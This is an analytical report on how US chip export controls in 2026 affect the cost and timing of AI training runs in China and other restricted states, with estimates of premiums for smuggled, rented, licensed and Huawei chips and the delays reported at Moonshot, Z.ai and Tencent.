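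Moonshot's search for chips shows how long it can take to gather them. By late July 2026 it was looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, which it planned to make much larger than Kimi K3, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. Four months later it had given up its plan for a data centre in Indonesia and was still searching. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that it had stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

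Tencent had far more money and ran into the same obstacle. *小微日活3000万*, a post by the Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), puts Tencent's third-quarter free cash flow at minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without prepayments. Tencent therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion) that quarter, mainly for computing power. After the remote-access rule came out, its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company was exiting some of its prepaid contracts. Tencent may get the money back, but it will have to find chips elsewhere.

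A developer can shorten the delay by starting training before all its chips arrive. Suppose that servers arrive at a steady rate over A months, and that the full cluster would need D months for the run. If training starts at once and spreads to each new server, the run ends after √(2AD) months, provided A is at least twice D. With six months of deliveries and a three-month run, training would end after six months, instead of nine if the developer waited for every server. The real saving would be smaller, because engineers have to reorganise the run each time the cluster grows.

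### Switching hardware and repeating failed runs

When Nvidia chips became scarce, Chinese developers had little practice with the alternatives. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Huawei's own published runs had used only several thousand chips each. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. This made good use of both, but it delayed the experience of training on Huawei chips that they would need if the Nvidia chips ran out.

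A switch costs time in two ways. Engineers first have to convert and test the training software, and the run itself is then more likely to fail. Suppose that each attempt fails with probability p, and that a failed attempt collapses halfway through on average. The expected running time is then:

expected time = planned time × (1 + 0.5 × p ÷ (1 − p))

For a 90-day run, a one-in-four chance of failure raises the expected time to 105 days, and a one-in-two chance raises it to 135 days. A developer that saves copies of the model during training may lose much less time. If the attempts fail because of a fault that nobody can fix, as seems to have happened when DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei chips, these estimates no longer apply and the developer has to go back to its old hardware.

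Extra spending helps less here than with running time, and even Huawei's engineers could not make DeepSeek's attempt succeed. A rich company can convert its software on a small test cluster while it keeps its Nvidia chips training the current model, so the switch takes engineers' time but doesn't delay a release. Even a run without failures would be slow, because Meituan's cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips would need about eleven months for the reference run, eight months longer than 1,020 B300 servers.

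Blablová and Rahman add that Chinese chip production is divided among dozens of developers, so each gets too few chips for a very large run. Baidu's chief executive has warned that China has too many language models. If the government or the market concentrated the chips in a few companies, those companies could train sooner, but other developers would be delayed instead.

### What Chinese companies expect

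The most specific forecasts come from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carried the Reuters story on 26 November, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally follow around January 2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) and Constantin both expect K4 around the middle of 2027 if the company is cut off.

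The forecast allows a rough estimate of how much of Moonshot's training capacity is abroad. If training filled the whole six months, a doubled interval would mean that half of the capacity was abroad. If training took only three months, with the rest spent on research, data preparation and testing, the run would have to grow from three months to nine. That would put two-thirds of the capacity abroad. Either share is consistent with The Information's report, relayed by KIberblick, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial for developing Kimi K3.

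Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. It then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but one of Reuters' sources said the remote-access rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

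Tencent made a similar forecast on its earnings call on 18 November. Lau said that the rule had set back everyone in China and would affect training, and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer. 卫夕指北 notes that Tencent had released a major version about every two months since the spring, most recently Hy4 on 4 November, and that investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year.

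Lau's remarks are more credible than the anonymous ones because an executive on an earnings call has good reason to play down bad news. The people who spoke to Reuters may know more about their companies' plans, but a company that has missed its own deadline has a motive to blame the US government. All three forecasts came within ten days of the rule's release, and none of the predicted delays had ended by early December.

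### How far Chinese models trail American ones

One measure of the gap is the date at which each country's developers first trained at a given scale. Data that Epoch AI published with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, include estimates of training computation:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
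| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |

GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP 30 months before Qwen3-Max did. Epoch AI labels its Qwen3-Max estimate speculative, and another Chinese model may have passed 10^25 FLOP earlier, so the gap could be shorter. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, but we have no reliable date for a Chinese model. If training compute for Chinese models grew four- to fivefold a year from Qwen3-Max's level, it would reach 10^26 FLOP between November 2026 and February 2027, about two years after Grok 3.

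Chinese models lag American ones by less on benchmarks than in the size of their training runs. Epoch AI calculates that they trailed the best American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Some Chinese models matched American ones that took far more computation. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 139 on the index, the same as Grok 3, which took almost 90 times as much. R1 had an advantage because DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length before answering, which raises scores on many of the tests.

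The gap seems to have narrowed further in 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites one from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) has the most recent comparison.

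| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global) | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's performance gap (ChinaTechNews.com) | June 2026 | 6%, against 10–15% over the previous year |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model (EconoTimes) | December 2026 | 93 days |

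Epoch AI's 2026 figure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep private. It is relevant to China because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. EconoTimes reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Kimi K3 came out, some analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

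The lag in months between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, and that a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. Suppose that the best American score was 140 in January and 150 in June, and that a Chinese model scored 146 in September. Matching it to the January model gives a lag of eight months, and matching it to the June model gives three. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 146 in April, which gives a lag of five months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines of this kind.

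The gap in ability depends on how fast the leading models improve as well as on the lag in months. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag of open-weight models in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best American score rose by about 28 points in 32 months, or less than one point a month, so a seven-month lag in that period equaled only about 6 points. Open-weight models seem to have shortened their lag in months without narrowing the gap in ability, because the leading models were improving faster.

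### How much of the delay comes from chips

Reuters' sources blamed part of the delays on safeguards against distillation rather than on chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy this way. Constantin reports that Anthropic traced more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A person familiar with Moonshot said the new safeguards had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

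Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, and one source attributed the delay partly to the safeguards. The rule can therefore account only for the further slip from the end of the year into 2027. The model's size may also have contributed to the delays, since GLM-5.5 is four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4 and developers often run into trouble when they scale up that much.

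Distillation and computing power can partly replace each other. A developer with few chips gains more from another model's answers, because it then needs less training and experiment of its own to reach a given level of ability. Moonshot and Z.ai are losing access to both at about the same time, so each loss probably does more damage than it would alone, and no calculation can divide the delay cleanly between them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the abilities that Chinese companies develop from domestic chips, talent and data from those they derive from American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation. A short lag on benchmarks may therefore partly reflect help that American companies can cut off.

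Staffing and strategy matter too. Tencent rebuilt its Hunyuan team from scratch, and in less than a year the team was among the leaders in China, according to Lau. The controls had not eased in a way that would explain this improvement. Tencent also decided in 2026 to sell more of its computing power to outside customers, and its revenue from renting out chips grew by more than 30 per cent between the second and third quarters. Some of those chips may be unsuitable for training, but Tencent could probably shorten the delay to its next model by renting out fewer of the others.

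Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones. Caixin Global puts American private investment at $285.9 billion, well ahead of any other country's. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think Chinese companies may accept slightly weaker models in return for lower computing costs. That choice is partly a response to the controls, but small companies with limited budgets would often make it anyway.

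Benchmark results provide little evidence that the controls caused long delays before November 2026. Chinese models gained on American ones in the first half of that year, while the price of a smuggled B300 server roughly doubled. Chinese companies may have been training abroad, where the markup did not apply, or still using chips they had bought earlier. The results cannot show how much faster these companies would have progressed without any controls, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules took effect.

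A better test will come in 2027, when Moonshot's K4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 are due. Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, while Constantin reports that Z.ai has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If access to foreign chips is the main cause of delay, Moonshot should fall further behind its old schedule than Z.ai. The insiders do forecast a longer slip for Moonshot, at six months or more compared with about three for Z.ai. But Moonshot's figure assumes that it loses all its foreign computing power, which may not happen, because foreign data centres can still apply for licences.

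## Combined estimates by size of run

In December 2026, a well-connected Chinese developer without licensed H200s would pay about 130 per cent extra for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, about 210 per cent for 10^26 and about 330 per cent for 10^27. The premium rises with size because each cheap source can supply only a limited number of chips. The estimate for 10^27 FLOP is largely theoretical, since a run of that size would use a year's output of Huawei's 910C.

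### The routes in order of price

A developer uses the cheapest chips first, starting with any it already owns, and turns to the next cheapest source when those run out. The table shows the supply curve, or the quantity of chips available at each price, for a mainland developer in December 2026. The last column shows how much work the chips could do in 90 days at the reference run's 35 per cent utilisation.

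| Route | Premium | What one developer can get | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s rented abroad without a licence | a few per cent | 214 chips from one provider | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Licensed H200s | 45–67% | 10,000 chips, for a few internet companies | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| B300s rented inside China | 40–130% | 256 chips in the best-documented deal | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Smuggled B300s, forward order | about 210% | 1,024 chips per order | 1.3 × 10^25 |
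| Huawei 910Cs | about 260–330% | 430,000 chips made in 2026, for the whole country | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| Smuggled B300s from stock | 320–370% | 200 to 300 chips in a typical order | about 3 × 10^24 |

The 910C row allows for the time that Huawei clusters lose, at 5.2 chips for each B300.

Developers can rarely combine these sources in one run, because chips in different data centres exchange results too slowly and Huawei's chips need different software from Nvidia's. When a run needs more computing power than one source can supply, the developer usually has to find another that can supply most of it, so the premium rises in jumps.

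A developer willing to wait can avoid most of the premium on a small run. A foreign provider with no other Chinese customers could rent it 214 B300s without a licence, enough to complete 10^25 FLOP in about 11 months at close to the world price.

### Premiums for three sizes of run

A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 820 B300s, and the number needed rises in proportion to the FLOP. For each size, the table gives three cases, which represent different kinds of buyer rather than a statistical interval. The low case is a company such as ByteDance or Tencent that has 10,000 H200s at the world price. The middle case is an AI company with good contacts but no H200s. The high case is a newcomer that pays dealers' prices for servers in stock or gets poor results from Huawei's chips.

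| Run (FLOP) | Case | Premium | Route | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Low | 45% | Licensed H200s | Beijing's import approvals |
| 10^25 | Middle | 130% | B300s rented inside China for three years | Finding 100 servers in one data centre |
| 10^25 | High | 370% | Smuggled B300s from stock | Dealers rarely hold so many |
| 10^26 | Low | 120% | H200s, then forward orders of smuggled B300s | Size of the H200 allocation |
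| 10^26 | Middle | 210% | Eight forward orders of smuggled B300s | Late deliveries and broken contracts |
| 10^26 | High | 570% | About 79,000 Huawei 910Cs | Faults and idle time |
| 10^27 | Low | 260% | About 425,000 Huawei 910Cs at 2025 prices | Huawei's output |
| 10^27 | Middle | 330% | The same chips at 2026 prices | Huawei's output |
| 10^27 | High | 570% | About 790,000 Huawei 910Cs | Nearly two years of Huawei's output |

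The estimates assume the following:

- Every run has to finish in 90 days.
- The unrestricted competitor uses B300s, either bought at about $550,000 a server or rented on a long contract.
- Both sides train in FP8, except in the comparison with the 910C, which has no FP8 mode. There both train in FP16. Against a competitor that trained in FP8, the 910C would cost about twice as much again.
- A forward order costs about a third less than a server in stock, as it did in September.
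- The price of the 910C has risen by half since 2025, as the 950DT's may have done in two months. The low case for 10^27 leaves this rise out.
- The developer owns no suitable chips, and its own orders do not move the market.
- Networking and electricity cost the same as elsewhere, and the figures leave out subsidies and the 25 per cent American charge on H200s.

The weakest of these assumptions is that orders do not affect the market. It is harmless for 100 servers, doubtful for 1,000, and plainly false for 10,000, which is why the table does not include smuggled B300s as a way to reach 10^27.

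The reference run costs about $59 million on servers the developer owns. If that cost scales with FLOP, the middle premiums add about $8 million at 10^25 FLOP, $125 million at 10^26 and $1.9 billion at 10^27. A run with 100 times the computing therefore has about 250 times the extra cost. Chinese companies also have less revenue to cover it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

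In the low case at 10^26, much of the premium comes from finishing the run in 90 days. In that time, 10,000 H200s can do 54 per cent of the run. If the company buys smuggled B300s for the rest, its premium is 0.54 × 45 + 0.46 × 213, or about 120 per cent. If it uses only the H200s, the run takes five and a half months and the premium stays at 45 per cent. Finishing 11 weeks sooner therefore adds about $45 million to the cost of the run, and the company would have to pay about $1 billion upfront for some 470 smuggled servers.

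### The scale of a run of 10^27 FLOP

Finishing a 10^27 FLOP training run in 90 days takes about 82,000 B300s, the equivalent of 186,000 H100s. That is 28 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI notes that this total was roughly equal to the computing power that the American developer xAI had at the time. The smuggled chips are divided among hundreds of Chinese buyers, and most are already running other work.

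A purchase that large would also be hard to hide. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged a sale of 2,400 chips, enough to trigger a compulsory on-site inspection by Nvidia. The run would need the equivalent of 34 such orders.

The largest known Huawei site, the data centre at Horinger, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The run would take almost seven months there at Nvidia's utilisation, or about a year with the losses typical of Huawei clusters. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which could therefore finish the same run in about two weeks.

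Chinese policy could change the estimate for a 10^27 FLOP run more quickly than American policy could. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, fewer than a third of them would be enough to complete the run in 90 days, at a cost premium of 45 to 67 per cent. Beijing would have to let the chips in and find enough electricity to run them, and two companies would have to pool their entire American allowances of 100,000 chips each.

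### How the premium grows over time

Suppose a state can get only one model of chip, at a price that never changes, while price-performance elsewhere improves by a share g each year. After t years, a run in that state costs this many times as much as it does elsewhere:

relative cost = (1 + g)^t

At 30 per cent a year, the relative cost is 2.9 after four years, a premium of about 190 per cent.

Nvidia's record suggests a somewhat faster rate for the chips alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled every two years (1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03 = 0.5 doublings a year), or grew 41 per cent a year. Memory bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 7 per cent a year, so an old chip falls behind much more slowly at running finished models than at training them.

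Whole clusters improve more slowly than chips because cables and power supplies do not get cheaper as quickly. IFP estimates that a training run costs 3.0 times as much on A100s, released in 2020, as on B300s, released in 2025. This is a compound increase of 25 per cent for each year between the releases. A run on V100s, released in 2017, costs ten times as much as on B300s, or 33 per cent more per year. Both rates fall to about 15 per cent if networking costs scale with chip speed. A rate of 30 per cent is reasonable, though somewhat high for a complete cluster.

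The next table compares the formula with the premiums on the routes that Chinese developers used. It assumes that they could get nothing better than the H100 after October 2022.

| Date | g = 15% | g = 30% | g = 41% | Premium on routes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 15% | 30% | 41% | up to 31% (H800s) |
| Late 2024 | 32% | 69% | 100% | 21–28% (smuggled H100s) |
| Late 2025 | 52% | 120% | 183% | 14% (smuggled B300s) |
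| Late 2026 | 75% | 186% | 300% | 45–67% (licensed H200s), 210–370% (smuggled B300s) |

For three years the formula predicted a growing premium, but the real one stayed flat or fell because Chinese developers were never confined to one chip. Smugglers brought in each new Nvidia generation within months, and foreign data centres rented out the same chips at close to the world price. In 2026 the premium on smuggled chips overtook the formula's prediction within a few months. Enforcement, Chinese import policy and rising demand raised the price of the B300 in Shenzhen. Ageing hardware was not a cause, because the B300 is the same chip in Shenzhen as in California.

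The gap in price-performance between the older H100 and the newer B300 hardly changed in the year to November 2026, because H100 rents rose by nearly 60 per cent and B300 rents by 58 per cent. The formula is a better guide for a state that cannot get access to new chips through smugglers or cloud companies. Even there it has a limit, since IFP finds that developers with free access to new chips have used each generation to train leading models for about four years. By the time the relative cost reaches about three, unrestricted developers have also stopped training leading models on the older chips.

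If Chinese developers cannot get Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Rubin cuts costs elsewhere by the usual 30 per cent a year, the middle premium for 10^26 FLOP would rise from 213 to about 307 per cent by the end of 2027, even if Shenzhen prices did not change. If the markup on forward orders also fell from 4 to 2, the premium would drop to about 122 per cent, so a change in the markup can outweigh a year of technical progress.

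Developers also move up the supply curve as their runs grow. At fourfold growth a year, a run becomes ten times as large in 20 months. In the middle case, the premium for a developer that started at 10^25 FLOP would rise from 130 to 210 per cent over that time, even if rules and prices stayed the same. Growth in supply softens this effect, but supply grows faster outside China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the market research firm IDC expected China's total AI computing power to grow by about 39 per cent a year from 2025 to 2028.

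Huawei's chips are unlikely to hold the premium down. Epoch AI expects the specified FP4 performance of Nvidia's best chip to rise from less than 7 times that of Huawei's best in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. Its projection for the Horinger site also supports this. The site cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent by late 2026, and the projected total for early 2028 works out to $94,000 per H100-equivalent, although both figures probably include buildings.

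### National totals as a check

If the ranking of routes is right, Chinese companies should have got most of their computing power from the cheap ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* allows a test. It adds up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
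| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Renting abroad was both the cheapest route and the largest. Smuggling supplied only a sixth. The markup was small until 2026, so smuggling was probably limited more by the volume dealers could move and the risks of the trade than by price. Chinese-made chips supplied a third despite costing at least twice as much for training. This fits with officials steering companies towards them and many of the chips being used to run finished models rather than train new ones.

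The rented chips seem more useful for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. It cites the delay in sending data between China and other countries, but during a run the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. A reader made the same point in a comment on the article and named Chinese limits on sending user data abroad as the bigger obstacle. Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3.

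The breakdown also gives a rough average premium for the computing power China had gathered before the 2026 price rise. The estimate excludes H20s, which mostly run finished models, and assumes a premium of 5 per cent on rented chips, 30 per cent on other legal imports and 25 per cent on smuggled chips. Chinese chips carry a premium of 106 per cent on paper, which makes the average about 45 per cent. Counting the time lost on Huawei clusters raises the premium on Chinese chips to 260 per cent and the average to about 100 per cent. The Shenzhen quotes are prices for new purchases, and are several times higher than what companies paid, on average, for the chips they already use.

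ChinaTalk published a second estimate by another writer, who worked out how many chips China would need to train and run its models. The result was nearly the same as the first estimate of 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two writers compared notes only after finishing, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

Official figures for chips inside the country are lower. Tao reports 788 exaFLOP a second in FP16 in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, and an IDC forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year. The reader who commented on ChinaTalk's article also cited a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaFLOP a second at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if that figure is also in FP16. ChinaTalk's estimate, excluding chips rented abroad, is equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. Officials have reason to exaggerate the total and no easy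 way to count smuggled chips, so a close match with ChinaTalk's estimate would be partly luck.

Epoch AI's import data, which come from customs records, suggest that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. That is about 2 million of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Estimates of rented chips vary the most. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationality. ChinaTalk's figure is near the bottom of that range. If the true number is several times higher, Chinese developers were doing much more of their work at the world price, and the November 2026 rule will cost them more than the middle estimates imply.

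Trade records support claims of large-scale smuggling but don't show how large it is. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the chip values in the two largest cases on Epoch AI's list, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, around 30 per cent of its median estimate of the smuggled total. Some of these chips may also appear in those cases.

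CNAS (2025) estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, but judges that they are unlikely to number in the millions China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. For the cost estimates, this rough scale matters more than the exact share, because even a large error in the smuggling figures would not make 82,000 B300s easy to find.

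### What statistical studies add

Estimating the premium directly would require the training bills of similar Chinese and American companies, which neither group publishes. Researchers have instead looked for changes in behaviour. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub made their own copies, or "forks", of projects related to language models, and compares the weeks around major American policy announcements with the weeks before.

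Forks linked to Chinese developers rose by 0.143 per project per week, and those linked to American developers by 0.012. The difference is about one extra Chinese copy of each project every eight weeks. It was largest around the controls that directly restricted advanced chips. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of a trained model.

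A higher price for computing should produce both results. But the methods that became more common mostly reduce the cost of adapting and running models, which suggests that many developers gave up on training large models of their own. Estimates of the premium on a run would miss this, because those runs never took place.

The study describes associations and does not establish that the controls caused them. Comparing Chinese with American developers accounts for events that affected both groups equally, but other events affected China more. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than three months before Washington restricted the H20, and its success could have drawn Chinese developers to open models even without new controls. The study also cites earlier research that found American restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards domestic technology. None of this work gives a price, so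 it supports the direction of the estimates but provides little evidence of their size.

### Russia and Iran

The evidence on other restricted states is much thinner. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reports that the reseller was offering the servers to Russian buyers. The reseller claimed they were ready to ship, though a new American rule had unsettled it. Stan reports that a Shenzhen vendor says he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Neither Russia nor Iran has a published price series like Shenzhen's, and nobody has estimated volumes for either in nearly as much detail as for China.

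The Chinese price still gives some idea of the Russian one. A vendor in Shenzhen has no reason to charge a Russian less than a Chinese customer would pay, so a server bought there should cost at least $3 million. If shipping it on to Russia adds 20 per cent, the premium on a run is about 400 to 460 per cent. A server in Malaysia could be much cheaper, because the November rule left owners there with chips they could no longer rent to Chinese companies. At twice the American price, the premium would be 71 per cent. But the owner can also try to smuggle the server into China, which should raise the Russian price towards the Shenzhen price, less the cost and risk of smuggling.

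Russia already has experience smuggling chips, but mostly ordinary components like those found in its cruise missiles, which export controls also cover (Fortune, 2026). These components are small and cheap, and a buyer can mix them into normal trade. B300s come eight to a heavy server worth half a million dollars, and Nvidia tries to track where they go. Russia's success in smuggling ordinary components is therefore weak evidence of whether it can get B300s.

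### A small state with no chip industry

The same calculation would apply to a small state, since a chip's speed and its price in the United States do not depend on who wants to smuggle it. A small state has the advantage of needing few chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 102 B300 servers, less than one standard forward order in China, and the state's purchases would not change the world price. If American rules allow its companies to rent abroad below the licence threshold, as they do for Chinese companies, it might never need more than 214 B300s at one provider.

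It would lack several things that kept China's premium down before 2026:

- **Its own chips.** In China, Huawei's chips put a rough ceiling on what a developer will pay for smuggled ones. A small state has no such ceiling, and Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) says that the forecast rests on orders from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and a small market could not support a chipmaker on that scale.
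- **Weakened chips.** Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for Chinese customers because they spent billions of dollars. It would hardly do the same for a country that wanted a few hundred servers.
- **An existing stock.** China had bought the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s legally, many of them before the rules tightened.
- **A grey market.** Chinese buyers can choose among many dealers and take broken chips to independent repair shops. A buyer with one supplier has to accept its price, and a failed server may stay broken.

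The fallback is the V100, an old chip that IFP notes needs no export licence, though broader sanctions would still keep it out of some countries. With a cheap network to match the slow chips, a run on V100s would cost about 3.4 times as much as one on B300s. Finishing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 29,000 V100s, all second-hand, so delay would probably be a bigger problem than cost.

For many purposes, a small state would do better to adapt an existing model than to train its own. Anyone can download the strongest Chinese open models and adapt them on a few servers, and Jin and colleagues found that researchers and developers in both China and the United States have used Chinese models this way. The extra cost of a training run then matters only to a state that wants a model it controls from the start, or one larger than any that developers give away.

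### Controls by many countries at once

American rules already claim authority over Nvidia's chips in any country. Other governments can add customs officers, prosecutors and control over their own factories. Each makes a difference because smuggled servers usually pass through several countries. If officers in each of n countries seize a share s of the shipments, the seller has to charge at least this multiple of the normal price to break even:

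markup = 1 ÷ (1 − s)^n

If three countries each seize 10 per cent of shipments, the markup is 1.37, and if each seizes 30 per cent, it is 2.9. Losses alone could explain the November markup of 5.5 if three countries each seized 43 per cent of shipments, or if a single country seized more than 80 per cent. The formula assumes that each country's checks are independent. Smugglers would switch to the weakest route, as they have done throughout Southeast Asia, so one transit country that does not enforce the rules can undo most of the effect.

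Foreign factories have mattered as much as foreign ports. According to IFP, every Huawei AI chip that analysts had publicly taken apart by October 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. About 430,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs among them depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If every supplier country had closed those channels in time, Huawei's main training chips this year would have been about 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory. Their combined rated performance equals that of about 120,000 H100s. After the usual losses, the full year's output of these chips would take about eight months to complete a single training run of 10^27 FLOP.

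Russia is the nearest thing to a test of controls imposed by a coalition, because the European Union, Britain, Japan and others have restricted technology exports to it alongside the United States since 2022. The offers from China and Malaysia show how chips can get around such controls. China is outside the coalition and has a large stock of the chips, so Russian buyers depend on what Chinese dealers will sell. Restricting China in the same way would require a coalition that included the Southeast Asian countries that now earn money from the trade. If they joined, China would have no larger neighbour to buy from.
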